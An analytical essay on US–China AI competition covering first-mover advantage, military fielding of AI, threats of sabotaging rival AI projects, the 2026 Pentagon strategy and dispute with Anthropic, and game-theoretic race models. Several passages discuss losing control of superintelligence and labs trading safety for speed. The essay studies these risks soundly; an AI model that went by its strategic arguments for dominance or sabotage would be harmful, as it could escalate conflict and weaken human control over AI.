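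Aschenbrenner uses nuclear history to argue that a state should win first and then offer its rivals a deal. He says American leadership made possible the agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But countries signed that agreement in 1968, almost two decades after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's sponsors. The history instead suggests that two roughly equal powers can agree to keep others out.

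In all three cases, the first mover gained much less from its months of exclusive possession than its technological lead would suggest. Only the tank clearly supports the view that followers gain more than inventors, and even there Germany, the follower, eventually lost the war. There are only three cases and they were hand-picked, so they can't show how often inventors lose.

### The usable window

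A leader's advantage on the battlefield begins when it fields a capability, which may be long after its researchers achieve it. Suppose the leader has a capability in month 0. It then has to buy equipment, connect the software, test everything and train people. Its rival reaches the same capability later, by the length of the lead, and has to do the same work. The time during which only the leader can use the capability is

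usable window = lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time.

Suppose the leader develops a capability 9 months before its rival but needs 24 months to field it, while the rival needs 12. Counting from when the leader develops it, the leader fields the capability in month 24 and the rival in month 21. The window is therefore 9 + 12 − 24, or −3 months, so the rival has the capability in the field three months before the leader does.

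Cutting a month from the leader's fielding time lengthens its window as much as adding a month to its lead. If the leader could field in 12 months, its window would be the full 9 months. To get the same window from research alone, it would need a lead of 21 months, more than double the highest recent estimate of US labs' lead over Chinese ones. So a state in this position should probably spend its next dollar on procurement, testing and training, unless it has already made all the easy improvements there.

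A positive window is useful only if it lasts long enough for the leader to achieve something with it. If disabling an enemy's air defences and exploiting the gap would take six months, a two-month window may only provoke an attack later. The rival can also end the window with a good enough defence, which may be quicker to field than a copy of the leader's weapon. Once the leader uses its system, the rival can see what works, which could shorten its own fielding time.

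### Which uses of AI skip slow fielding?

Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that AI has to be integrated with hardware or other systems to have a military effect. That can take years if the AI controls aircraft or ships, but it may take very little time if the AI can run in a data centre and act through existing networks.

Cyber operations are the clearest example. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos needed only about seven weeks to prepare an attack. If both states can field a new hacking model in two months, a state with a nine-month lead can use its model for the full nine months before its rival fields an equivalent. Pruet and colleagues describe cyber ability as a possible case of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a narrow area but not equally good at everything. The leader might therefore gain a large advantage in hacking well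 before it has anything like superintelligence.

A cyber advantage is easy to lose. Once defenders discover an attack, they can fix the flaw and often repair the damage. Many important military systems also have no direct connection to the internet. An attacker would gain most by hacking quietly to gather information, or by hacking just before its ordinary forces moved, in which case it would still need those forces. Hacking alone could possibly shut down a major military, as Aschenbrenner suggests, but the attacker would have to break into a great many different systems at about the same time and keep them disabled.

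Intelligence work may also need little new equipment. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could infer protected information from facts that are not secret, or rediscover technical secrets through research. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it private for years before outside researchers published the same idea. A sufficiently good AI could do this work in a small data centre without a rival noticing.

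Better military planning could bring sudden advantages. A state whose AI plans six steps ahead can set traps for one whose AI plans only four, because a move that looks good four steps ahead may turn out badly by the sixth. Pruet and colleagues expect the leader's options to increase suddenly when its planning passes such a threshold. Planning software is quick to install, but commanders have to trust it enough to follow surprising advice. Horowitz expects most military AI to be used away from the battlefield, in areas like logistics and personnel, where adopting it also requires changing how people work.

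AI may design a better sensor in a week, but a state still has to manufacture thousands of them, and the same is true of drones. The uses that fit the strong claim's short timetable are therefore mostly software, while many of the uses that would let a state hold territory or intercept missiles depend on factories.

### From better AI to more power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how progress towards AGI could increase or reduce the international power of the United States or China. A state can be first and still end up weaker, for instance by spending heavily on the wrong technology or by frightening others into joining forces against it.

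Pruet and colleagues identify three ways AI could change the balance between states: by affecting their ability to use or deter force, the resources their power depends on, and how well they understand what others are doing. Compute is central to the second. If scientific progress depends on how much AI a country can run, a state with ten times as many chips might pull steadily ahead, but otherwise it may have wasted a great deal of money on them. Better understanding can help keep the peace by exposing false alarms, but it can also encourage a state to attack if it becomes confident of winning.

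A lead can fail to produce a result at several points along any of these routes. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, argues that better AI must first provide a specific competitive advantage. The state then needs a "theory of victory", an account of how that advantage will achieve its goal despite the enemy's response. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some applications, but thinks bottlenecks elsewhere and enemy countermeasures will limit their number. The lead may also be too small or too brief to matter.

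The American debate often skips the steps between leading in AI and dominating militarily. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Someone also has to mine the minerals, build the factories, make the drones and organise the units that use them. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects to treating a top ranking as military dominance. That objection applies equally to an American lead.

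China's strength in manufacturing might put it in a better position than its AI models alone would. That would be a reason for the United States to worry about drones and factories, but only indirectly a reason to train a stronger model sooner.

### Attacks before the project is finished

A state that believes superintelligence would give its rival a decisive military advantage has a reason to act before the rival builds it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman) uses this point to argue against racing to build superintelligence, from assumptions that supporters of the race share. It accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give this advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might consider a limited attack on it less dangerous than letting it succeed.

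Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. In the first, its rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. In the second, the leader keeps the project secret, but its need for electricity and chips would make it very hard to hide. In the third, the rivals expect to win themselves, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

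A leading state that gets through this period might still lose control of its AI system. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that AI would have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm all other militaries before they could respond, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. Even if the state kept control, a few people would hold overwhelming power inside the country, which conflicts with the project's aim of protecting democracy.

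Katzke and Futerman illustrate the appeal of racing with an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. On these numbers, the United States should build. But suppose racing also brings a chance of a ruinous war before the project is finished. Once that chance exceeds about 11%, the total risk from racing is more than 20%, and holding back is safer. This calculation still understates the risk of racing, because it assumes that an American project would eliminate the chance of China getting there first.

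They give the resulting trust dilemma payoffs like these (A's comes first in each cell):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that B will do the same. That condition is easy to meet, but only because racing alone is worth just 2 to A. If A valued it at 9, because it expected to win quickly and safely, it would need to think the chance of B holding back was more than one in two. So *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive only if leaders take the dangers of winning seriously, and many supporters of racing don't.

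Results from a RAND race model are more pessimistic, suggesting that incentives will favour acceleration until states have ways to coordinate and all know that they share the risks. The two analyses are compatible, because mutual restraint can be the best outcome for everyone and still be unattainable until each side can check on the other.

A state that is behind has more reason to attack if the leader's advantage would come suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it rates the harm of falling under a rival's control at 100. Attacking would do it 20 units of harm, including retaliation, and would halve the chance of that outcome. If the state sees a 30% chance that the leader will gain control, the expected harm is 30 from waiting and 35 from attacking, so it should wait. At 50%, the expected harm is 50 from waiting and 45 from attacking, so it should attack. If AI advances gradually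 and the harm of falling behind is only 30, attacking is never worthwhile. Pruet and colleagues describe the same contrast between gradual and abrupt progress.

Leaders' beliefs matter here, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the collection edited with the University of Pennsylvania that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's exercises who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures. People may be bolder in an exercise than in a real crisis, but the result suggests that officials who accept the strong claim would act on it.

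Researchers disagree about whether moving faster would reduce this danger. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the riskiest time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and states cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open as well as fast, but competitors who fear theft have good reasons to be secretive.

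Slow fielding makes the leader's position worse. In the worked example, the leader has a capability for 24 months before its own forces can use it, and its rival may fear that capability in the meantime. The rival can wait if it knows that it will field its own first. Otherwise, the leader looks dangerous to the rival before the capability offers any protection.

### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

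Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to use this temptation as a deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state which tries to dominate through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, by anything from covert interference to physical attack, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

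In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious point at which an attack would be justified. Each would grow more suspicious of the other, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

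He also thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had to hurry. But deterrence by sabotage requires both sides to be ready to strike first. This is probably the most serious objection, because it applies even if sabotage would work.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal, arguing that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably as aware of AI's importance as American ones. To critics who call the threat coercive, it replies that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. These arguments make it more believable that states would try sabotage, but they don't establish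 when a state should start or how it could stop a small operation from leading to a larger one.

*Against racing to AGI* is more sympathetic to deterrence, since it would make both sides slow down, whereas racing makes both speed up. But the paper expects the threat to delay progress rather than stop it for good. It also warns that projects may become well protected against hacking and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of a missile attack, which would be far more dangerous to make or carry out. Deterrence therefore works best while AI projects are vulnerable, and every developer has good reasons to protect its own.

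Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so he doesn't think states will face a single moment of danger. Recent progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, which supports his view that fields will advance unevenly. But progress in those fields has sped up, which gives less support to his view of the pace.

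### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

A state that can't count on winning the AI research race or stopping its rival can try to make sure that losing isn't fatal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper from April, recommends this for the United States. It calls for making the US AI industry harder to knock out and developing ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without relying on reaching AGI first or trying to slow anyone down.

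Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack once each knew that its forces could survive one. Mazarr similarly proposes spreading out and protecting AI infrastructure, backing up essential systems and preparing society to function during disruption. He also wants China and the United States to promise publicly not to attack each other's AI projects, although he accepts that they don't trust each other enough for promises to do much on their own.

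In the earlier example, the leader fields its system three months after its rival. To be safe, it only has to hold out for those three months, even if it loses the race. Spare command centres and well-defended networks might be enough, and they would also be useful against many other threats. They would help much less if the rival gained 25 years of military progress in those three months, but very few forecasts are that extreme.

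Preparations to survive an attack can look like preparations to launch one. If the United States disperses and conceals its data centres, China will find it harder to see what they are used for and to interfere with them. American officials may see this as purely defensive, but Chinese officials who fear a bid for superintelligence could conclude that they should act before the work is complete. Mueller's paper in the 2025 collection therefore considers reassurance, including offers to share technology or be more open, alongside protection and threats of retaliation. Retaliation is a weak deterrent against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

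## Should a military field today's AI or wait for better systems?

A military that wants to use a lead in AI, or survive a rival's, has to decide what to buy this year. If it fields today's systems, its people start learning to use them, it gathers data on how they perform in real operations, and it has them available if war comes soon. But it may also cut testing short and commit its money to a design that will be out of date in a year or two. The arithmetic of putting off a long computation doesn't settle this decision, because a military that waits may be attacked in the meantime, whereas a scientist loses only time.

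To use invented numbers, suppose a war will start within the next five years. Today's system would be worth 10 in that war, and next year's would be worth 20.

| Choice | War in year 1 | War in years 2 to 5 | Average if each year is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field today's system and keep it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| Field today's system, then replace its AI model | 10 | 20 | 18 |

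If the military can't change the system after buying it, it should buy now only if it thinks war is more likely in the first year than in the other four combined. If it can put next year's model into this year's system, fielding early is better than waiting even when the danger in the first year is small, as long as replacement costs less than the gain, which is 2 here.

Many military systems fall in between. Suppose a new model provides only half the improvement, because the rest depends on better sensors and chips. The upgraded system is then worth 15 and early fielding averages 14, so waiting is better again unless the chance of war in the first year is above one in three.

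The table leaves out what staff learn by using AI. If a force waits for next year's system, its staff will have never used this year's. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who refuses to look at any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once, partly to make them practise what the official calls a different skill.

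### Replaceable models and fixed hardware

Models that run in a data centre are the easiest to replace. A Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. At that speed, using this year's model barely delays the switch to next year's.

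The military also needs the legal right to change its AI systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must get intellectual property rights from its contractors if it wants to modify and upgrade these systems with or without the contractors' help. Otherwise it may have to wait for the original contractor and pay whatever that contractor asks.

A drone is much harder to improve after purchase. Its onboard chip limits the size of model it can run, and its sensors limit what any model can detect. Even simple hardware can also take a long time to field, as the Replicator programme shows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon unveiled the programme on 28 August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. The first part of the programme was for autonomous systems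 cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them.

By the deadline the programme had produced hundreds of drones, according to Congressional Research Service findings reported by Responsible Statecraft. Its former director, T.S. Allen, also said hundreds had been delivered and suggested that there were "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified, The Washington Times (2025) reports. If Allen was right, much of the delay came between ordering the drones and receiving them, and a better AI model would have done little to shorten it.

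Replicator's shortfall is a weak argument for waiting. If building drones takes two years however good the AI is, a military that starts later will also finish later. It makes more sense to start early on factories and airframes, give the drones spare computing capacity, and choose the model as late as possible.

Buying in rounds also limits how much money a military commits to early designs. The Pentagon's later programme for small drones starts with 30,000 from 12 suppliers at $5,000 each and works up to an order of 150,000 from five suppliers at $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. In total, the programme aims to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion. The first round would take about 15% of the money, which would give units drones to train with and leave most of the budget for later designs. These figures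 are targets, which the programme may miss, as Replicator did.

Modular design makes a new model faster to install but doesn't shorten its certification. A new model may fail in situations that the old one handled well, so the old test results don't guarantee that the new one is safe. If a full evaluation takes four months and a better model comes out every three, a military that completes every evaluation will always be using a model at least four months old.

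### The US strategy of January 2026

The US government has chosen to field AI quickly. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now also known, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and says that "speed wins". He directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. The order doesn't require every unit to switch models every month.

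Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also lists testing, certification and security approvals among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

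Scores on Epoch AI's index have recently risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, a military that receives a model 30 days late is a little over 1 point behind, and one that receives it six months late is 7 points behind. Even the shorter delay could be serious for hacking or finding software flaws, where one new model can be far better than the last, but it hardly matters for summarising reports.

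Whether Hegseth's judgement about risk holds also depends on how the AI is used. If a model summarises a document badly, someone can check the summary and the department can withdraw the model. But one of the strategy's seven leading projects develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A mistake there could kill people before anyone notices a pattern of errors. It would be better to base the amount of testing on how much harm an error could do and how easily people could reverse it, but the strategy contains no such scale.

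In practice, the choice is more often between a model tested for one month and one tested for four than between an imperfect model and a perfect one. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the side favouring speed argued that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. That may be so, but few people propose waiting for perfection.

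Inkstick also objects that the department will judge success by how fast the military adopts technology, not by how reliable that technology is. This is mostly fair, since Hegseth asks for measures of "mission impact" as well as speed and usage, but not of reliability. A later memo from President Trump partly fills the gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it brings testing in-house and requires contracts to assure that AI is reliable enough for its task and robust beyond expected conditions.

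The 30-day target may also measure the wrong delay. Another official told Vincent anonymously that 20 minutes with Claude, Anthropic's model, on a home computer could do work that took four hours on government systems, though this is one person's estimate. The department's GenAI.mil platform had recently added new models from leading labs, but the official couldn't build agents on it, connect it to other software or use it inside an inbox. A newer model wouldn't remove these restrictions, so some of the largest gains from fielding AI may come from fixing them.

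### A supplier that was hard to remove

Hegseth's strategy calls for designs that let other companies replace a component without help from the main contractor. Within two months, the department was trying to replace one of its most important AI suppliers.

Vincent wrote in an October article that Claude had become the first leading model on the government's classified networks, through Anthropic's work with Palantir and Amazon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that Claude was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and suggests targets. US forces used Maven in the war with Iran in 2026.

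The strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human control. As the dispute worsened, a senior official predicted that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On 27 February, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

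The original ban covered all business between defence contractors and Anthropic, including non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department later narrowed it to work on defence contracts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September.

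About a month later, the Air Force told contractors to "stand by", which meant that for the time being they didn't have to remove Anthropic products that connected to its systems. The outcome of Anthropic's lawsuits could change that again. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the guidance was temporary and that the order to remove Anthropic across the department was absolute.

Contractors had a practical problem as well as a legal one. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought from one firm relies on a model from another. Without knowing this, it can't replace the model. Breaking Defense points out that even making an accurate inventory can be complicated.

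The military's own systems moved faster. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that Maven had moved months earlier. In August, officials had said that close to 100% of systems had moved, so they may have been counting different things. Changing suppliers therefore took more than six months, compared with four days for the Gemini update. This suggests that replacing a supplier is much harder than updating a model, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because the department was replacing a product in many places at once.

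The department also made an exception for Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department, was using it by 19 April despite the ban. Officials later described this use as experimental. The NSA was testing the military's defences and looking for weaknesses in foreign networks. One recently departed official said that shutting Mythos down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

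Michael has said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon should not rely on a single model because the leading model changes so often. He was defending the ban, but he is right. He also said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Their preference is little evidence of what the military gave up, because the ban also kept those users from using newer versions of Claude.

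The legal position is unsettled. A judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, but a federal appeals court upheld the ban on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Contractors could spend months removing software that they are later allowed to use.

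The lesson for the Pentagon is to have a second model working before it is needed. It doesn't follow that the Pentagon should have waited before fielding Claude. Testing and integrating a spare costs money, but without one, a supplier can leave the military with nothing by withdrawing, falling behind or quarrelling with it. A military that can't replace its model in practice is in the table's first row, even if it planned to be in the third.

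### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

How much a military should spend on AI depends on what it expects AI to become. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides American national security thinkers into three camps.

| Camp | Expectation | Budget choice | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | AGI is imminent, and the first country to get it will probably stay ahead for good | Huge data centres for training models, even if that means scrapping a new fighter or attack submarine | Share costs with allies and build some data centres abroad |
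| Marathoners | AI will change one sector at a time, and adoption will be decisive | Running existing models cheaply and widely, with smaller data centres near the users | Invest in other technologies such as quantum computing, or prepare a site for a huge training campus |
| Skeptics | AGI is decades away, if it comes at all | Ships and long-range weapons, with AI only where its benefits are clear | Little beyond watching how AI develops |

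Some of these strategies are better hedges than others. Webster warns that if the sprinters are wrong, the United States could waste hundreds of billions of dollars while China secures its industrial lead. Building data centres abroad spreads that cost but could give Chinese companies access to advanced chips. The skeptics' approach saves money if they are right, but catching up would be even more expensive if they are wrong. Webster recommends the marathon approach for now because a government can speed it up or slow it down as the evidence changes.

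He made that recommendation in August 2025, when he thought AGI was unlikely in the near term. That is much harder to assume now that OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks unaided. Anthropic's 2026 sales have also weakened the skeptics' comparison with the dot-com bubble, at least where it implied that few people would find the technology useful.

Progress has therefore been closer to what the sprinters expected, but their claim about permanent advantage remains just as uncertain. The US lead over Chinese labs is still measured in months, and nobody knows whether automated research would make it last.

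The sprinters' and marathoners' budgets also conflict less than they used to. Webster contrasted training new models with running finished ones. But AI agents that do research are also finished models, so a data centre built to run them can serve soldiers one month and researchers the next. A government unsure which camp is right can build capacity that suits both, an option it doesn't have once it has cancelled a submarine.

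### China's emphasis on adoption

Chinese leaders have mostly treated AI competition as a long-term effort. Webster found few organisations in China, apart from DeepSeek, racing to build AGI, and little public evidence that the state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. He cites the analyst Will Rinehart's judgement that Chinese policymakers care far more about spreading AI widely in the near term. Webster also cites reports that many Chinese data centres stood unused, but this no longer looks like a sign of low demand because Chinese companies have been renting so many chips abroad.

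China's main policy for its armed forces is military-civil fusion. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes it as a comprehensive plan, developed over the past decade, that speeds technologies with both civilian and military uses to the People's Liberation Army. In principle, this should shorten the time between a Chinese lab's discovery and its military use, and so the period in which only the United States can use a new capability.

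Much less is public about what the Chinese military intends to field and when. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, which is a forecast, not a purchasing plan. Webster mentions that China may be secretly committed to reaching AGI first, and may be considering an enormous AI data centre for a military complex in Beijing.

The policy therefore doesn't guarantee that Chinese forces will adopt AI faster. Even if a state orders its companies to share technology, its commanders may distrust it or its networks may be unable to run it. Replicator missed its target despite strong support from Pentagon leaders.

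### Several races at once

Kahl and Mitre argue that governments make a mistake when they plan for a single race to AGI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China:

- inventing the best AI
- integrating AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies
- integrating it into the economy
- supplying the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use
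- a "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety.

They think the United States leads narrowly in invention but is in a far more precarious position in the rest. American agencies buy slowly, resist changing how they work and don't get early access to the latest models, while military-civil fusion gives China a structural advantage. The four-day Gemini update suggests the Pentagon has since become faster at installing models. But the broader complaint probably still holds, since one official's work takes twelve times as long on government systems.

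The five races draw on some of the same resources, and a policy that helps in one can hurt in another. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's model, then restored it two weeks later. The restriction might have protected a lead in invention, but cutting off foreign access could drive Europeans to Chinese models, according to the New York Times report. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic likewise protected its freedom to use AI as it wished, but cut most of the military off from one of the best American suppliers.

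For a defence ministry, the conflict between fast integration and the race to the bottom matters most. Hegseth's waivers should help the United States field AI sooner, but if China responds by cutting its own testing, both sides will have less reliable weapons and neither may gain any time on the other. Kahl and Mitre recommend narrow cooperation on safety, perhaps starting with sharing information about AI accidents, while the two countries keep competing elsewhere. They don't explain how much speed in one race is worth giving up for safety in another, and a list of races isn't enough to work that out. A ministry has to judge this for each system, and it can reasonably move much faster with software it can withdraw overnight than with a weapon it will keep for twenty years.

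## Why would a developer deploy before its system is ready?

A developer may deploy a system it knows needs more work because a rival might deploy first. Suppose a lab agrees that its new model needs six more months of testing. If a competitor might release a similar model in three months, the lab may decide to release in two. Economists call this *preemption*, moving earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not move first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the commercial version, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

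### How the fear of coming second moves the date

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out the logic in 1985 for two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Suppose a lab with no rivals would release its system in month 12, when it is finished, and earn 10. Each month earlier that it releases reduces its earnings by 1. If a second lab is competing with it, suppose whichever releases second earns 4.

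If lab A plans to release in month 12, lab B can release in month 11 and earn 9 instead of 4. A can expect this, so it prefers month 10, and B then prefers month 9. The undercutting stops at month 6, when releasing first earns 4, the same as releasing second. By then, releasing too early has eliminated the extra gain from being first, which was 6 in month 12.

The first release comes later when second place is worth more, even if the winner's profit from a finished system stays the same. If the second lab earned 8, the first release would come in month 10, but if that lab earned nothing, the release would come in month 2.

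Preemption doesn't always happen. If both labs could release together in month 12 and earn more than 9 each, neither would gain by releasing a month early. Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms may wait when the gain from preemption is small enough.

### When does a laggard give up?

A lab that is far enough ahead might not need to hurry. In a patent race, only the first to finish gets anything, so a firm that expects to lose should stop spending. Suppose a patent is worth 10, each step towards it costs 2, and firms take one step a month. Firm A needs three more steps and firm B needs four. A will keep going because it can spend 6 to win 10, so B can't catch it. B should give up now, and A can then take its time.

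Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in 1983 that even a tiny lead can have this effect if the leader can see what its rival is doing and respond. But the laggard stays in the race if it has a chance to leapfrog. If B could spend 2 on an idea with a 30% chance of winning the patent outright, the attempt would be worth 3 on average, so B should try. Harris and Vickers also found that a laggard drops out when progress is certain, but that both firms keep working when it is uncertain, and work hardest when they are close together in the race.

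AI development looks much more like the leapfrogging case. OpenAI leapfrogged Google, and a lab that hides its best models can't use them to discourage rivals. A lab that comes second can still sell its model. We should therefore expect laggards to keep competing, which keeps pressure on leaders to deploy early.

### Trading safety for speed

In these economic models, hurrying wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of a disaster. Each team in its model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if s = 0.7, there is a 30% chance that the AI causes one.

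A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It then has two options:

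- let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average
- undercut the leader, which is worth just under s − Δ.

Undercutting is better if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Under the paper's formula, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. To take full precautions, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

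(The runner-up could also threaten to drop all its precautions, which would force the leader down to s = Δ. But if the leader ignored the threat, the runner-up would win and cause a certain disaster, which is worse for it than losing, or no better if enmity is 1. The formula reasonably leaves such bluffs out.)

The formula implies that two exactly level teams take no precautions, even if they hardly mind losing to each other. At e = 0.01, each would get 0.99 by letting the other win safely, yet their race is certain to end in disaster. This happens because the slightest cut in safety turns a tie into a certain win. In real races, such a small cut rarely guarantees a win, so the model probably exaggerates the danger of a close race.

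### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team draws its capability at random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so high capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
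|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity, more teams and, more surprisingly, more information all make a disaster more likely here. A team that knows it is in a close race can win outright by cutting safety slightly, while the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability.

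There are exceptions. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%). This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. When capability matters little and enmity is low, letting teams see everyone's capability can be safer than letting them see only their own.

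This result does not mean that labs should hide their progress from one another. According to the paper, secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect the model leaves out. The result also depends heavily on the model's sharp finish line, since not knowing rivals' progress helps mainly by making that line less sharp.

### Would fewer labs be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and catastrophe is more likely when AGI arrives.

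They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology and ask for regulation while building it as fast as they can.

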